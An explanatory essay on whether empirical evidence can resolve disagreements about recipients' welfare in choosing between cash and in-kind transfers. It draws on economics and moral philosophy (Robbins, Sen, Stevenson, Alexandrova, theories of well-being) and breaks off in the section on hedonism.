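# Can Evidence Settle Disagreements About Welfare? Subjective Benefit, Paternalism and the Design of Transfer Programmes

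## What the dispute is about

Transfer programmes give money, goods or services to people whom a government or charity considers poor or at risk. Examples include food rations, housing vouchers, free health care and monthly cash grants. Economics textbooks have long favoured cash, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Yet *The Form of Transfers* (Gadenne and Singhal, 2024) points out that goods and vouchers remain the main form of social protection in much of the world. *Redistribution* (Finkelstein, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, counts most transfer spending in the United States as aid in kind. Some of the reasons for this are practical. Others come from a disagreement between the people who pay and the recipients about what would improve the recipients' welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them.

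### A household, an official and $150

A hypothetical household has $600 a month of its own. An agency will add either $150 in cash or a parcel of food that would cost $150 in the local shops. The household wants the cash, but the official who runs the programme thinks the food would be better for them.

Whether they have anything to disagree about depends on how the household would spend the cash, which would raise its budget from $600 to $750. Suppose it would spend $220 of that on food and $530 on everything else. If it gets the parcel instead, it eats the $150 of food, buys another $70 worth with its own money, and has $530 left for everything else, the same as it would with cash.

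Now suppose the household would spend only $100 on food after receiving cash. It would then have $100 of food and $650 of other goods. With the parcel, it has $150 of food and $600 of other goods. It would like to shift $50 from food to other goods, but it can't, because it already spends none of its own money on food.

| Food spending if given cash | Outcome with $150 in cash | Outcome with the $150 parcel |
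|---|---|---|
| $220 | $220 food, $530 other goods | $220 food, $530 other goods |
| $100 | $100 food, $650 other goods | $150 food, $600 other goods |

Economists call an in-kind transfer inframarginal when it is no larger than the amount of that good the household would have bought if given cash. A larger transfer is marginal. The same $150 food parcel is inframarginal for a household that would spend $220 on food and marginal for one that would spend $100. *SNAP Matters* (2022), a book on the American food stamp programme, graphs the difference as a kink in the budget line, because the household can spend its own income on anything but the benefit only on food.

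The arithmetic assumes that the parcel contains food the household would have chosen anyway, and that the household can add to it. A sack of poor-quality rice with a shop price of $150 may be worth much less to people who would have bought better rice. Finkelstein contrasts food stamps, which people can top up with their own money, with public housing, where a family generally has to take the flat as it is. If the household could sell $50 of the food at full price, it would end up with $100 of food and $650 of other goods, just as with cash, but Gadenne and Singhal note that buyers can be hard to find and that selling may be illegal.

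Marginal transfers seem to be uncommon in some of the largest food programmes. Gadenne and Singhal cite estimates that the rice quotas in India's Public Distribution System, which sells food and fuel below market prices, were inframarginal for 93% of households between 2003 and 2012, and that Indonesia's rice transfers were inframarginal for 97%. These figures don't account for differences in quality between the rations and market food. Moffitt (1989), in *Estimating the Value of an In-Kind Transfer*, found no detectable effect on food spending when Puerto Rico replaced food stamps with cash in 1982. The stamps had been inframarginal for most recipients, though Moffitt also found signs of widespread trafficking, which would have made the stamps more like cash for the remaining recipients.

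So the choice between food and cash, however heatedly argued, may make no difference to what most people in a programme eat. That conclusion assumes that people treat a food benefit like any other income, but Wilde and Ranney report in *The Distinct Impact Of Food Stamps On Food Spending* that empirical research has contradicted this prediction. The size of the transfer matters as well as its form. If the agency gave the household that wants $100 of food an $80 parcel and $70 in cash, the household would buy another $20 of food and have $650 left, as it would if the whole $150 had come in cash.

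### What the official has to believe

The household that would spend $100 is the case worth arguing about. Suppose it would accept no less than $130 in cash instead of the parcel. Then the parcel, which costs $150 in the shops, is worth $130 to the household.

The standard tool for this calculation is the expenditure function, which Autor (2004) introduces to MIT students as preparation for valuing food stamps. It gives the smallest budget a household needs to reach a given level of satisfaction at given prices. In this example, the smallest budget that would leave the household as satisfied as the parcel does, *E*, is $730. The cash value of the parcel is *E* minus the household's own income of $600, which is $130.

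The household's answer also implies a value for the extra food. With $130 in cash it has $730, and if it still spends $100 on food, it has $630 for other goods. It considers that exactly as good as $150 of food and $600 of other goods, so it values the additional $50 of food at $30 of other goods. An official who says that the parcel is better for the household than $150 in cash must think the household undervalues the extra food, because the food would have to be worth more to the household than the $50 of other goods it gives up to get it.

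Officials can favour food without believing this. If the agency could assemble the parcel for $110, the household would prefer the parcel to $110 in cash (Finkelstein doubts that governments usually have such a cost advantage). Food may also discourage applications from people who are not in need, or please the taxpayers who fund the programme. None of these reasons makes the parcel better for this household than $150 in cash.

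Several claims could justify the higher figure. The adults may not know how poor their diet is. They may know, and want to eat better, but run out of cash before they get to the market. The person who named $130 may have been speaking for himself and not for the children. Or the official may think that eating well is good for people whether or not they care about it. Each claim needs different support, and only the last could still hold if everyone in the household were well informed, acted as they meant to and spoke for themselves.

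Oliboni (2026) argues in *Revealed Preference is a Very Strong Normative Prior* that officials should start by doubting their own judgment. The essay imagines a development economist who teaches poor consumers about the dangers of leaded paint, checks that they have understood, and then finds them still buying it. They may be acting against their own interests, or the economist may have missed something, such as that they use the cheap paint on roofs, where children are unlikely to meet the chips. An official may similarly not know that a household grows its own vegetables or is a week from eviction. This is a thought experiment, so it cannot tell us how often the outsider is the one missing something. It is also most persuasive where the people who choose bear the consequences themselves, and a small child has no say in the food the parents buy. Still, it shows that the official owes the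 household some account of what it has got wrong, since the fact that it chose differently is no evidence of a mistake.

### Three questions in one

"They would only waste it" is a common objection to cash transfers that combines three claims. The first is a prediction about what people will buy. The second, which is only implied, is that they do not really want those things or would regret buying them. The third is that the purchases would do them no good. Replying "but they want the cash" answers at most one of these claims.

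Part of the dispute is about what will happen, such as whether the household will spend $100 or $220 on food and whether its children will grow better on the parcel. If the official expects the household to spend the money on alcohol, that is also a forecast, and Gadenne and Singhal report that a growing body of research does not support it.

What recipients want is also a matter of fact, and officials can guess wrong in either direction. Gadenne and Singhal describe a survey by Khera of 1,200 rural households in nine Indian states, in which two-thirds preferred food to cash. An official who gave those households cash to respect their wishes would have misjudged what most of them wanted.

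*What is good for them?* Suppose the official and the household both expect food spending of $100 with cash, know what the parcel would do for the children's diet, and accept that the adults want the money. The official can still think the household would be better off eating more, and the household can disagree. More figures on food spending will not settle this disagreement unless the two also agree on what the figures are supposed to measure.

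Whether people want something and whether it will do them good are separate questions, but wanting it is some evidence that it will, since people usually know their own circumstances better than an agency does. This evidence can mislead, and anyone who treats the two questions as one will not notice when it does.

### Three meanings of "subjective"

At about this point somebody is likely to remark that benefit is subjective anyway. The remark can mean at least three different things.

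"Subjective benefit" may mean a benefit that *depends on the person's attitudes*, an effect that is good for her because she wants, values or enjoys it. An objective benefit is good for her whether or not she does. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, puts the issue as an old Socratic question about whether we want things because it is good to have them, or whether it is good to have them because we want them. A benefit is not subjective in this sense merely because it is in the mind. Knowledge is at least partly a mental state, but someone who thinks it improves a person's life even when that person cares nothing for it is treating it as an objective benefit.

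The remark may mean that the benefit *differs from person to person*. Peanuts nourish one child and endanger another, and a labourer needs more food than a clerk. Neither difference depends on what these people want. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, makes the related point that people who believe in objective benefits can readily agree that your own knowledge, not somebody else's, makes your life go well.

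Or it may mean that a claim about benefit is *only the evaluator's opinion*, so that there is nothing to find out. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, gives "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" as an example of a judgement subjective in this way, and contrasts it with the statement that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632.

Something can depend on a person's attitudes without being a mere matter of opinion, as Searle's example of pain shows. A pain exists only because somebody feels it, yet a man who truthfully reports a pain in his lower back is stating a fact, and its truth does not depend on what any observer thinks of it. Wants are like pains in this respect. Shogenji applies this to welfare. If it is a fact that you want to achieve something at work, and a fact that you have achieved it, then on the theory that welfare consists in getting what you want, it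 is a fact that your life has gone better to that extent. Hawkins (2010), in *The subjective intuition*, builds the same idea into the definition of a subjective theory, on which how well a person fares is a fact that depends on facts about what goes on in her mind or would go on there in other circumstances.

The household's $130 is a finding of this kind. An investigator could offer the household the parcel or $110, then the parcel or $120, and so on, and record when it switches to cash. She could repeat this a month later, or ask each adult separately. Shogenji treats a person's values as something to learn from what the person says and does, using more evidence to decide between rival interpretations, as in any other empirical inquiry. The finding is uncertain because people misreport and change their minds, but that does not make it a matter of taste. An official who dismisses the $130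 as "just subjective" confuses uncertainty with taste, and so does a defender of cash who argues that nobody can ever be wrong about what benefits the household.

Even a careful series of offers to a household cannot show that getting what it wants is what makes it better off. That claim depends on a theory of welfare, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right and how to classify the theories. Raibley, in the 2013 encyclopedia entry *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, concludes that there may be no neat line between subjective and objective theories, and Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, return to the question of where to draw it. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) reserves "subjectivist" for theories on which individuals decide what makes their own lives go well, which excludes hedonism, the view that welfare is pleasure.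 In a dispute about aid, it is usually quicker to ask speakers what they mean by "subjective".

### The forms a transfer can take

Aid agencies and economists use the names of the transfers loosely. These definitions mostly follow the CALP Network's *Glossary of Terminology for Cash and Voucher Assistance* (2023), which humanitarian agencies use:

- **Cash transfer:** money, on paper or by phone or card, that the recipient may spend on anything.
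- **Voucher:** a paper or electronic token that the recipient can exchange for a set value or quantity of particular goods or services, usually with approved sellers.
- **In-kind transfer:** the good or service itself, such as food, housing or health care.
- **Conditional transfer:** a transfer in any of these forms that people receive only if they do something, such as send their children to school.

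A condition is something people must do to get aid, while a restriction limits what they may use it for. Cash that depends on school attendance is conditional but unrestricted, and a food parcel left at every door is restricted but unconditional. Definitions of in-kind aid vary. Finkelstein uses Currie and Gahvari's definition, which includes vouchers and targeted subsidies, so two people who quote figures for "in-kind aid" may be counting different programmes. In-kind transfers also differ in how much they limit choice, from a voucher for one brand of flour, which is close to a parcel, to a voucher for anything in a large shop, which is close to cash.

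### The steps in judging a dispute

Someone who has to decide between the household and the official can work through the case in this order:

1. Separate the claims that evidence could settle from those that it could not.
2. Choose a standard of benefit, so that "better for the household" has a definite meaning.
3. Find out what the recipients want, and how strongly.
4. Test whether those wants rest on good information and a fair range of options.
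5. Find out what taxpayers and donors want, and whether they have the facts right.
6. Decide whether anything justifies overriding the recipients' wishes for their own good, which is the problem of paternalism.
7. Choose between cash, vouchers and goods.
8. Read the trial results, allowing for the fact that people value the same outcomes differently.
9. Decide what to do if the household and the official still disagree.

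## Separating what evidence can settle from what it cannot

The official and the household could learn from a study what the cash would buy and what more food would do for the children. Economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about whether people can also learn from a study how much the effect on the children matters compared with the other things $50 can buy.

### Means, ends and attitudes

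The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) wrote that people who disagree over policy may differ about ends or about the means of reaching them. Scientific analysis can often help with means. If people differ about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if the difference is small. Robbins imagined a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. It would probably never agree on whether charging interest is moral, but it should manage at least a majority report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, though Lenin might dissent.

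Robbins thought science could not compare different people's satisfactions, which matters a great deal for transfer programmes. We can find out which of two goods A prefers by asking A or watching what A does, but Robbins could see no test of whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Economists therefore had no scientific basis for saying that a transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. By this standard, it is a fact that the household values the parcel at $130, but the claim that the household needs the money more than the taxpayers do is a convention or a moral judgement. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, thinks this goes too far. Nobody can rank everyone's satisfactions on a single scale, but it is not absurd to say that $1,000 matters almost nothing to Bill Gates and enormously to someone about to lose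 her home.

Robbins thought economists could help people who want different things by working out what they must give up for each end and which ends conflict. He thought many of the most pressing difficulties in public life arise because people want incompatible things without noticing. An agency has this problem if it wants a household both to choose freely and to eat $150 worth of food a month, when the household would choose to eat $100 worth.

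Milton Friedman was more hopeful about how much science could settle. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, summarise his 1953 view that policy differences usually come from different judgements in positive economics, the study of what is and what will be. In his example, supporters and opponents of a legal minimum wage both want poor workers to earn more, but they disagree about whether it would raise those workers' earnings or put them out of work. If transfers are like this, the official and the household should mostly stop arguing once they know what the parcel does.

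The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described the same division as one between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains it with several of his own examples. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when they favour things that cannot all happen. For example, John's mother does not want him to play football, because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so they disagree only in attitude. A union and a company arguing about pay usually disagree in both ways, because they want different wages and also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford.

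Stevenson thought most moral arguments were like the one about pay. The official and the parents may both want the children to thrive and disagree only about whether the extra food would help. Or they may expect the same improvement in the children's growth and disagree about whether it is worth $50 of other goods. If they differ on both points, agreeing about growth will remove one source of the dispute but may leave the other.

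Beliefs and attitudes also affect each other. Employees who learn what their chief executive earns may start to disapprove of her, so new facts can change an attitude even when they do not logically require the change. Attitudes can also shape beliefs, as when people who want another beer persuade themselves that the pub is still open. Similarly, an official who dislikes handing out cash may be quick to believe stories about recipients who spend it on alcohol.

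### Would she keep the judgement if the facts were different?

Robbins treated the morality of charging interest as a clear case of a dispute that argument cannot resolve. The economist Amartya Sen asked how anyone could know that. A woman who condemns interest may do so because she believes it ruins borrowers, and she might change her mind if she learned that it mostly doesn't. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), Sen calls a value judgement basic for the person who holds it if no conceivable change in her factual assumptions would make her revise it. Otherwise it is non-basic, and people can dispute it by disputing the facts.

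Putnam quotes examples from Sen. If someone says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation, we can ask whether she would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If she would not, her judgement is non-basic. If someone else says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output, and his view rests on a theory about inflation, we can dispute the theory. He may then fall back on the judgement that the government should not do anything that causes inflation, and we can ask what that judgement rests on.

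If a person would give up a value judgement under even one change in the facts, the judgement is not basic. If she would keep it, that shows only that this particular change makes no difference, and there are always more changes to try. Nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts, so even someone who honestly says that nothing would change her mind may be wrong. Sen concluded that "no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

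Suppose the official says that the $150 parcel is better for the household than $150 in cash. An interviewer could test her judgement like this:

| Suppose that... | The official would give | What her answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| With cash, the household would spend $220 on food | Either, since the outcome is the same | Her judgement depends on a forecast of food spending |
| It would spend $100, but the children eat at school and would grow equally well either way | Cash | She wants the food for the sake of the children's growth |
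| The children would grow better on the parcel, but the family would fall $50 short on its rent and lose its home | Cash | She does not put growth above everything else |
| The home is safe, the children would grow better on the parcel, and the parents know this and still want cash | The parcel | Her judgement does not depend on the parents' ignorance |
| The same, and every other family in the district would choose as these parents do | The parcel | It does not depend on these parents being unusual |
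| The same, but the extra growth would bring no later gain in health, schooling or earnings | Cash | She values growth for what it leads to |

The official's answer to the sixth question shows that the view she gave in answer to the fifth still depended on facts. She now seems to believe that a healthier and better educated adult life is good for a child even if the parents would prefer something else, and a fact nobody has thought of yet might change her mind about that too. The interview has also identified several things worth finding out, including how much the household would spend on food, whether it is behind on the rent, and whether growth at this age affects later health.

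Another official might answer the second question differently and give the parcel even if the children would grow no better on it. Then the children's growth cannot be her whole reason. She may think public money should pay only for necessities, which is a view about public spending rather than the household's welfare.

The method relies on what people say they would think in situations they have never faced, and an official may give the answer that sounds most reasonable. Real cases help where they exist, such as a district where the children already eat at school. The household should also answer the questions. Parents who want the cash might change their minds if they learned that their youngest child was anaemic.

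Sen also distinguished compulsive value judgements, which commit a person to a choice whatever else she values, from non-compulsive ones. Most are non-compulsive. Someone can call one thing nicer than another and still refuse to buy it because it costs too much. Similarly, the official can think the parcel is better for the household but give it cash, because she also thinks the decision belongs to the parents. Even if she and the parents agreed about what was good for the household, they would still have to settle what the agency should do.

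### Words that describe and judge at once

Someone who says that the household would "waste" the money is both describing what it would buy and condemning it. Philosophers call concepts that do this "thick". "Cruel" and "courageous" are standard examples, and Putnam adds others from the study of poverty, including "well nourished", "premature mortality" and "self-respect". If all the words we use for welfare mix fact and value, it may be impossible to separate factual claims about welfare from value judgements.

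The obvious reply is to split each word into a neutral description and an expression of approval, as the philosopher R. M. Hare tried to do. Sen followed Hare's approach in 1967. On that account, the descriptive part of "courageous" is roughly that an act fits the normally accepted standards of courage. Putnam objects that it would then be a contradiction to say that those standards wrongly count some rash acts as courageous. Socrates could say this without contradicting himself, and might be right. A health worker can likewise tell a village, without misusing the phrase, that children whom everyone there calls well nourished are not. Her use of the phrase depends on a view of what a child needs, and her view differs from the villagers'.

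This is a good argument against the idea that a laboratory could certify a child as well nourished without anyone deciding what counts. It is a weaker objection to Sen's test, in which the interviewer changes the supposed facts and sees whether the judgement changes, because the test does not require us to sort words into factual and evaluative ones. Putnam also accepts that we can distinguish facts from values for particular purposes. He objects to the idea that the distinction divides all our judgements into those we can reason about and those we cannot. The interviewer should still ask about meals, kilograms and days of illness rather than say "Suppose the children would be well nourished either way", because what counts as well nourished is in dispute.

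Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, finds the same mixture in whole hypotheses. She defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists who test this claim may measure the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, life satisfaction, or a set of strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning. Choosing any of these measures means taking a position on what makes a life go well.

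The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid taking such positions. Alexandrova develops his proposal by rewriting mixed claims as conditionals, such as "if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes are associated with less of it." Anyone can accept that conditional, whatever they think well-being is. But Alexandrova argues that researchers must still choose which definition to use. They could take it from the community they study, but its members disagree with each other. They could study every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but researchers face similar choices at every stage, such as deciding which kinds of parental involvement count as healthy.

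She also thinks a strict division of labour would exclude a useful way of learning about values. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. The official in the table learned about her own values in a similar way, by thinking about what growth leads to.

Alexandrova therefore keeps mixed claims, but worries about two ways they can go wrong. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they hold a view at all. As an example of the second, she quotes a British Treasury economist who declared that "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes that researchers state the value assumptions in their methods and measures, check whether disagreements about values would affect the result, and consult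 the people concerned. Sometimes one sentence is enough to state an assumption, for example that the study counts people as doing well when their pleasant feelings outweigh their unpleasant ones.

An agency might report that its parcels "improved child welfare" on the basis of an index combining vaccination, school attendance and infant mortality. Under Alexandrova's first rule, it would have to say how it defines child welfare and why those figures indicate it. The parents could then object to the definition without disputing the figures. For somebody judging a dispute, Nagel's conditional sentences serve much the same purpose, even if Alexandrova is right that they cannot rid a science of values. The official and the parents can both accept the sentence "If what matters most is the children's growth, the parcel is better" while still disagreeing about whether growth matters most.

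### What might remain once everyone has the facts

Suppose the official and the parents agree about every forecast, have thought the matter through, and still disagree. In *Moral Disagreement*, Tersman (2021) calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers can hope for. The number and nature of such disagreements depend partly on what one thinks a value judgement is.

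*Emotivists* such as Stevenson hold that moral language is used to express attitudes and influence other people's, whether or not it also describes anything. Since two people can agree on all the facts and still have different attitudes, emotivists expect that some disputes may remain even when all the facts are known. Stevenson thought that rational argument could not resolve these disputes, though something else might. The official might win the parents over with a moving story about a malnourished child, but on this view she would not have proved them wrong.

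*Defenders of idealised desire* hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want after some kind of correction. For Richard Brandt, the desires that count are those that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For Peter Railton, a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. If either is right, whether cash is good for the mother depends on her psychology and not on the official's attitude. Defenders of these views can accept that fully informed people may want different things for themselves without any of them being mistaken. They can also expect conflicts between one person's good and another's, such as the mother's and the child's, to remain once the facts are known. Brandt did not assume that knowing the facts would lead everyone to the same moral attitudes. According to Tersman, Brandt's 1954 study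 of the Hopi found differences from white Americans in basic moral attitudes that Brandt could not explain by differences in factual belief. Other scholars have criticised that conclusion.

*Realists* believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If the official says the agency ought to give food and the parents say it ought not to, at least one of them is wrong. Realists tend to expect disagreement to shrink as people overcome bias, self-interest and lack of reflection, though they can allow that we may never discover some truths. Derek Parfit argued that it was too early to give up hope of agreement among moral philosophers, because people had been doing secular moral reasoning for such a short time.

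For *relativists*, the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of the speaker, the speaker's group or the person assessing it. People who share standards can still contradict each other, and evidence may show which of them is right. If the official and the parents have different standards, each may be saying something true. In the crudest version, each merely reports an attitude, so that "the agency ought to give food" means "I approve of giving food". A common objection is that they would then not be disagreeing. Some relativists answer by adopting the emotivists' account of disagreement as a clash of attitudes, which they say can occur even when both statements are true.

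A long-running dispute does not show that the emotivists or the relativists are right, because real disputes rarely take place in ideal circumstances. Tersman discusses research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who traced some of the extra violence among white men in the American South to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris and other philosophers have tentatively argued that the disagreement between North and South over such responses would probably survive full information. A realist can reply that few of the people involved have tried to make their moral beliefs systematic and consistent, and that this is a failing just as a lack of information is.

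Agreement would not settle the matter either, because emotivists can explain it by pointing out that people have similar psychologies and so come to like similar things. Disagreement also persists on questions that almost everyone thinks have a factual answer. For example, economists have given widely different estimates of how women's working hours respond to wages, but few of them conclude that there is no fact about how hours respond.

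### Testing Friedman's conjecture on economists

Economists are a convenient group for testing Friedman's conjecture, because they regularly give opinions on policy and can put numbers on their forecasts. In the summer of 1996, Fuchs and colleagues surveyed labour and public economists at the American universities with the 40 leading economics departments. Sixty-five labour economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 public economists (66%) replied. They marked on a continuous scale how strongly they favoured various policies, and gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as the number of teenage jobs that a higher minimum wage would destroy. They also answered four questions about values, covering income redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility.

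In a survey of labour and public economists, a rise in the petrol tax was the only one of 13 proposals on which at least three-quarters of the respondents took the same side. Their policy opinions followed their values much more closely than their empirical estimates. Among labour economists, the median correlation between an answer about values and a policy opinion was 0.53, compared with 0.19 between a policy opinion and an estimate that should in theory bear on it. Among public economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.15.

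The values answers alone accounted for 47% of the variation in labour economists' support for raising payments under Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash programme for poor American families, after an adjustment for the number of questions. Their estimates of how far women's working hours respond to pay accounted for none of it. On the minimum wage, Friedman's own example, the expected loss of teenage jobs had no significant relationship to support for an increase once the researchers controlled for values and political party. But beliefs about facts sometimes mattered more. Public economists' views on whether states should finance schools depended strongly on whether they thought it would raise test scores, and had no significant relationship to their values.

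The questions about values do not isolate basic values in Sen's sense, so the survey is weaker evidence against Friedman than it looks. Fuchs and colleagues say that the answers could be called "non-specific" policy preferences. An economist may want more redistribution because she thinks it would reduce crime or keep families together, and she might change her mind if it didn't. Using a person's support for redistribution to explain her support for a particular redistributive programme is also somewhat circular. And for the cash programme, the analysis used only one estimate, of how working hours respond to pay, though an economist's opinion might well depend on what the money does for children. The survey shows that economists with the same estimates often favour different policies, but it cannot show that they would still do so if they agreed about everything relevant.

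Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found much more agreement. They studied how a panel of prominent economists, drawn equally from the top seven American departments, responded to 80 statements from the University of Chicago's business school. Only 6% of responses opposed the consensus, and on 32 of the statements no two panellists directly contradicted each other. On statements with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than on those with none, and the share opposing the consensus was 8 points lower. Gordon and Dahl looked for liberal and conservative camps but found none, even on statements where views about distribution or market failure might have divided the panel.

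Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously, since people who said they were uncertain did not count against it. They counted it as consensus when 41% of the panel was uncertain whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1% and everyone else who gave an opinion disagreed that they would. If everyone who did not give the most common answer counts as a dissenter, measured dissent rises from 6% to 30%. Gordon and Dahl also used their own judgement to decide which literatures were large.

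The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different kinds of questions. Fuchs and colleagues asked which policies economists favoured, while many of the panel's statements were about what would happen, such as whether fracking would raise American exports. Fuchs and colleagues also mention a survey of 464 economists that found considerable consensus overall but a very high level of disagreement on the seven questions that plainly asked what the government should do. With a large body of research, economists may therefore agree on the effects of a food parcel but still disagree about whether to hand it out.

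Surveys like these cannot show whether learning a fact changes people's minds. To test that, researchers have to give information to some people and not to others. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) did this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, using online experiments that showed randomly chosen Americans figures on income inequality and taxes. People who saw the figures became much more concerned about inequality, but their support for most taxes and transfers hardly changed. The estate tax was an exception. When people learned how few estates pay it, support for raising it roughly doubled.

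These results fit neither Friedman's conjecture nor its opposite neatly. A false belief about who pays seems to have held down support for the estate tax. The researchers attributed the small effects elsewhere partly to low trust in government, so those effects are not clear evidence that people's views on transfers rest on values. Someone who thinks inequality is a serious problem but doubts that the government can do anything about it holds a belief about what programmes achieve, and different facts might change that belief. An experiment of this kind tests one belief at a time, so a null result rules out only that belief as an explanation. A later section describes an experiment that corrected people's beliefs about the recipients of food aid.

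### Signs that a dispute has the wrong label

People often describe a factual dispute as one about values because it sounds more tolerant or saves them the trouble of finding out. The clearest sign is someone saying "we just have different priorities" before anyone has made a forecast. The official and the parents could each write down how much the household would spend on food if it got cash and how the children's weight would change over the next year. If the official writes $60 for food and the parents write $200, they disagree about what would happen and don't yet know whether their priorities also differ.

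Treating a whole subject as a matter of values, as Robbins did with the morality of interest, is also suspicious. People arguing about aid often treat "dignity" this way. An agency can ask recipients whether they feel humiliated when they queue for parcels, even though what dignity requires is partly a question of value. A supporter of cash who refuses to ask because dignity is beyond measurement may be avoiding a test of their own guess about how recipients feel.

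In the opposite case, people keep arguing about facts when they really disagree about something else, and they change their reasons but not their conclusion. An official first opposes cash because she thinks people will spend it on alcohol. When she sees evidence that they don't, she says that cash will push up local prices, and when prices hold steady, she says that it will discourage work. Each worry may be reasonable, and she may honestly hold all three. But if she would still oppose cash after all three were answered, another study will not persuade her. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask economists whether new findings would change their views on policy, and what kind of findings would do so. It would be useful to ask the official and the supporter of cash the same questions before anyone pays for a trial.

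The description of a result can also introduce a value judgement. If a trial finds that children who received parcels gained more weight, and the press release says that parcels "work better", that claim assumes the programme's purpose is weight gain. The children's parents can accept all the trial's figures and still disagree that parcels work better.

Arguments about whether there is "enough evidence" are especially hard to label. Alexandrova describes a view, which she traces to the philosophers Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, that how much evidence we should demand for a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to get it wrong. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly little evidence could be enough to act on. Suppose the official and a colleague both estimate that one household in ten would spend the cash in a way that left its children hungry. The official thinks this is too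 many, but her colleague thinks it would be worse to deny the other nine the money they want. Even if a better survey put the figure at 9% or 11%, they would still disagree about which mistake to risk.

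## Choosing a standard of benefit

To check whether the parcel is better for the household than cash, we need some idea of what makes a life go better or worse. A household that would spend only $100 on food if it received cash gets $50 more food each month from the parcel and $50 less of everything else. Suppose the $50 would otherwise pay for a $30 television subscription and a $20 gift to the family's church, and that the extra food would spare the youngest child three days of illness a year.

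Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three types, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. Depending on the type, the best life for someone is the happiest one, the one that best fulfils his desires, or the one with the most of certain things that are good for him regardless of his tastes. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, and theories based on a person's values or capabilities do not fit neatly into any of the three types.

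The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates two questions that a theory has to answer: which things are good for people, and what makes them good. People can agree about which things are good but disagree about why. A hedonist thinks health is good for the child because illness is unpleasant. Someone who believes welfare consists in getting what you want thinks health is good for her because she wants to be well. Both would welcome three fewer days of illness, but they may disagree about how much television those days are worth.

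### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could do a person good if she never felt any better for it. In the household's case, a hedonist would weigh the evenings of television against the hunger and illness that the food prevents, counting the child's discomfort as well as the parents' enjoyment, and might well conclude that the parcel does the household more good.

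An old objection to hedonism is that it implies enough of a trivial pleasure would outweigh anything. If an oyster feels a faint pleasure, a long enough oyster life would be better than eighty good years as a human. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. His critics reply that if the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is better for some reason other than being more pleasant, pleasantness is not all that matters.

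The best-known counterexample to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you liked best for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Most people who would refuse to plug in seem to care about more than how life feels. The same problem arises if clinic staff with a broken scale tell parents every month that their daughter is growing well when she isn't. The parents may be as happy as if she were. Hedonists have to say that, until the parents find out, they are doing just as well as they would if the news were true.

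A hedonist can accept that this sounds wrong and try to explain why. People tend to find pleasure by caring about things like raising children or writing novels for their own sake, rather than by pursuing pleasure directly, so we would have good reason to value such things for themselves even if only pleasure mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as a stand-off and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after a quick mention of the experience machine.

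A hedonist government would need to know how people feel from hour to hour. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people go through the previous day episode by episode and report how strongly they felt various emotions. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed summarising these reports with a "U-index", the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, objects that very few people think of their own welfare in this way. A government ought to take this objection seriously because it has to defend the index to the people whose welfare it measures, even though a strict hedonist could reply that what is good for people doesn't depend on what they believe is good for them.

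### Is pleasure a subjective benefit?

Hedonism is hard to classify as a subjective or an objective account of benefit. For a hedonist, the television subscription is good for the father only because he enjoys it, which makes it a subjective benefit. But if hedonism is true, his enjoyment of the football is good for him even if he thinks pleasure is worthless and wants only to serve God. In that respect, hedonism resembles an objective list with pleasure as its only item.

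L. W. Sumner, quoted in Conly's *Moral Paternalism* (2018), defines a theory of welfare as subjective if it makes being well off depend on having a favourable attitude towards one's life. Hedonism is not subjective in this sense, because a person could have many pleasures and still have a low opinion of their life.

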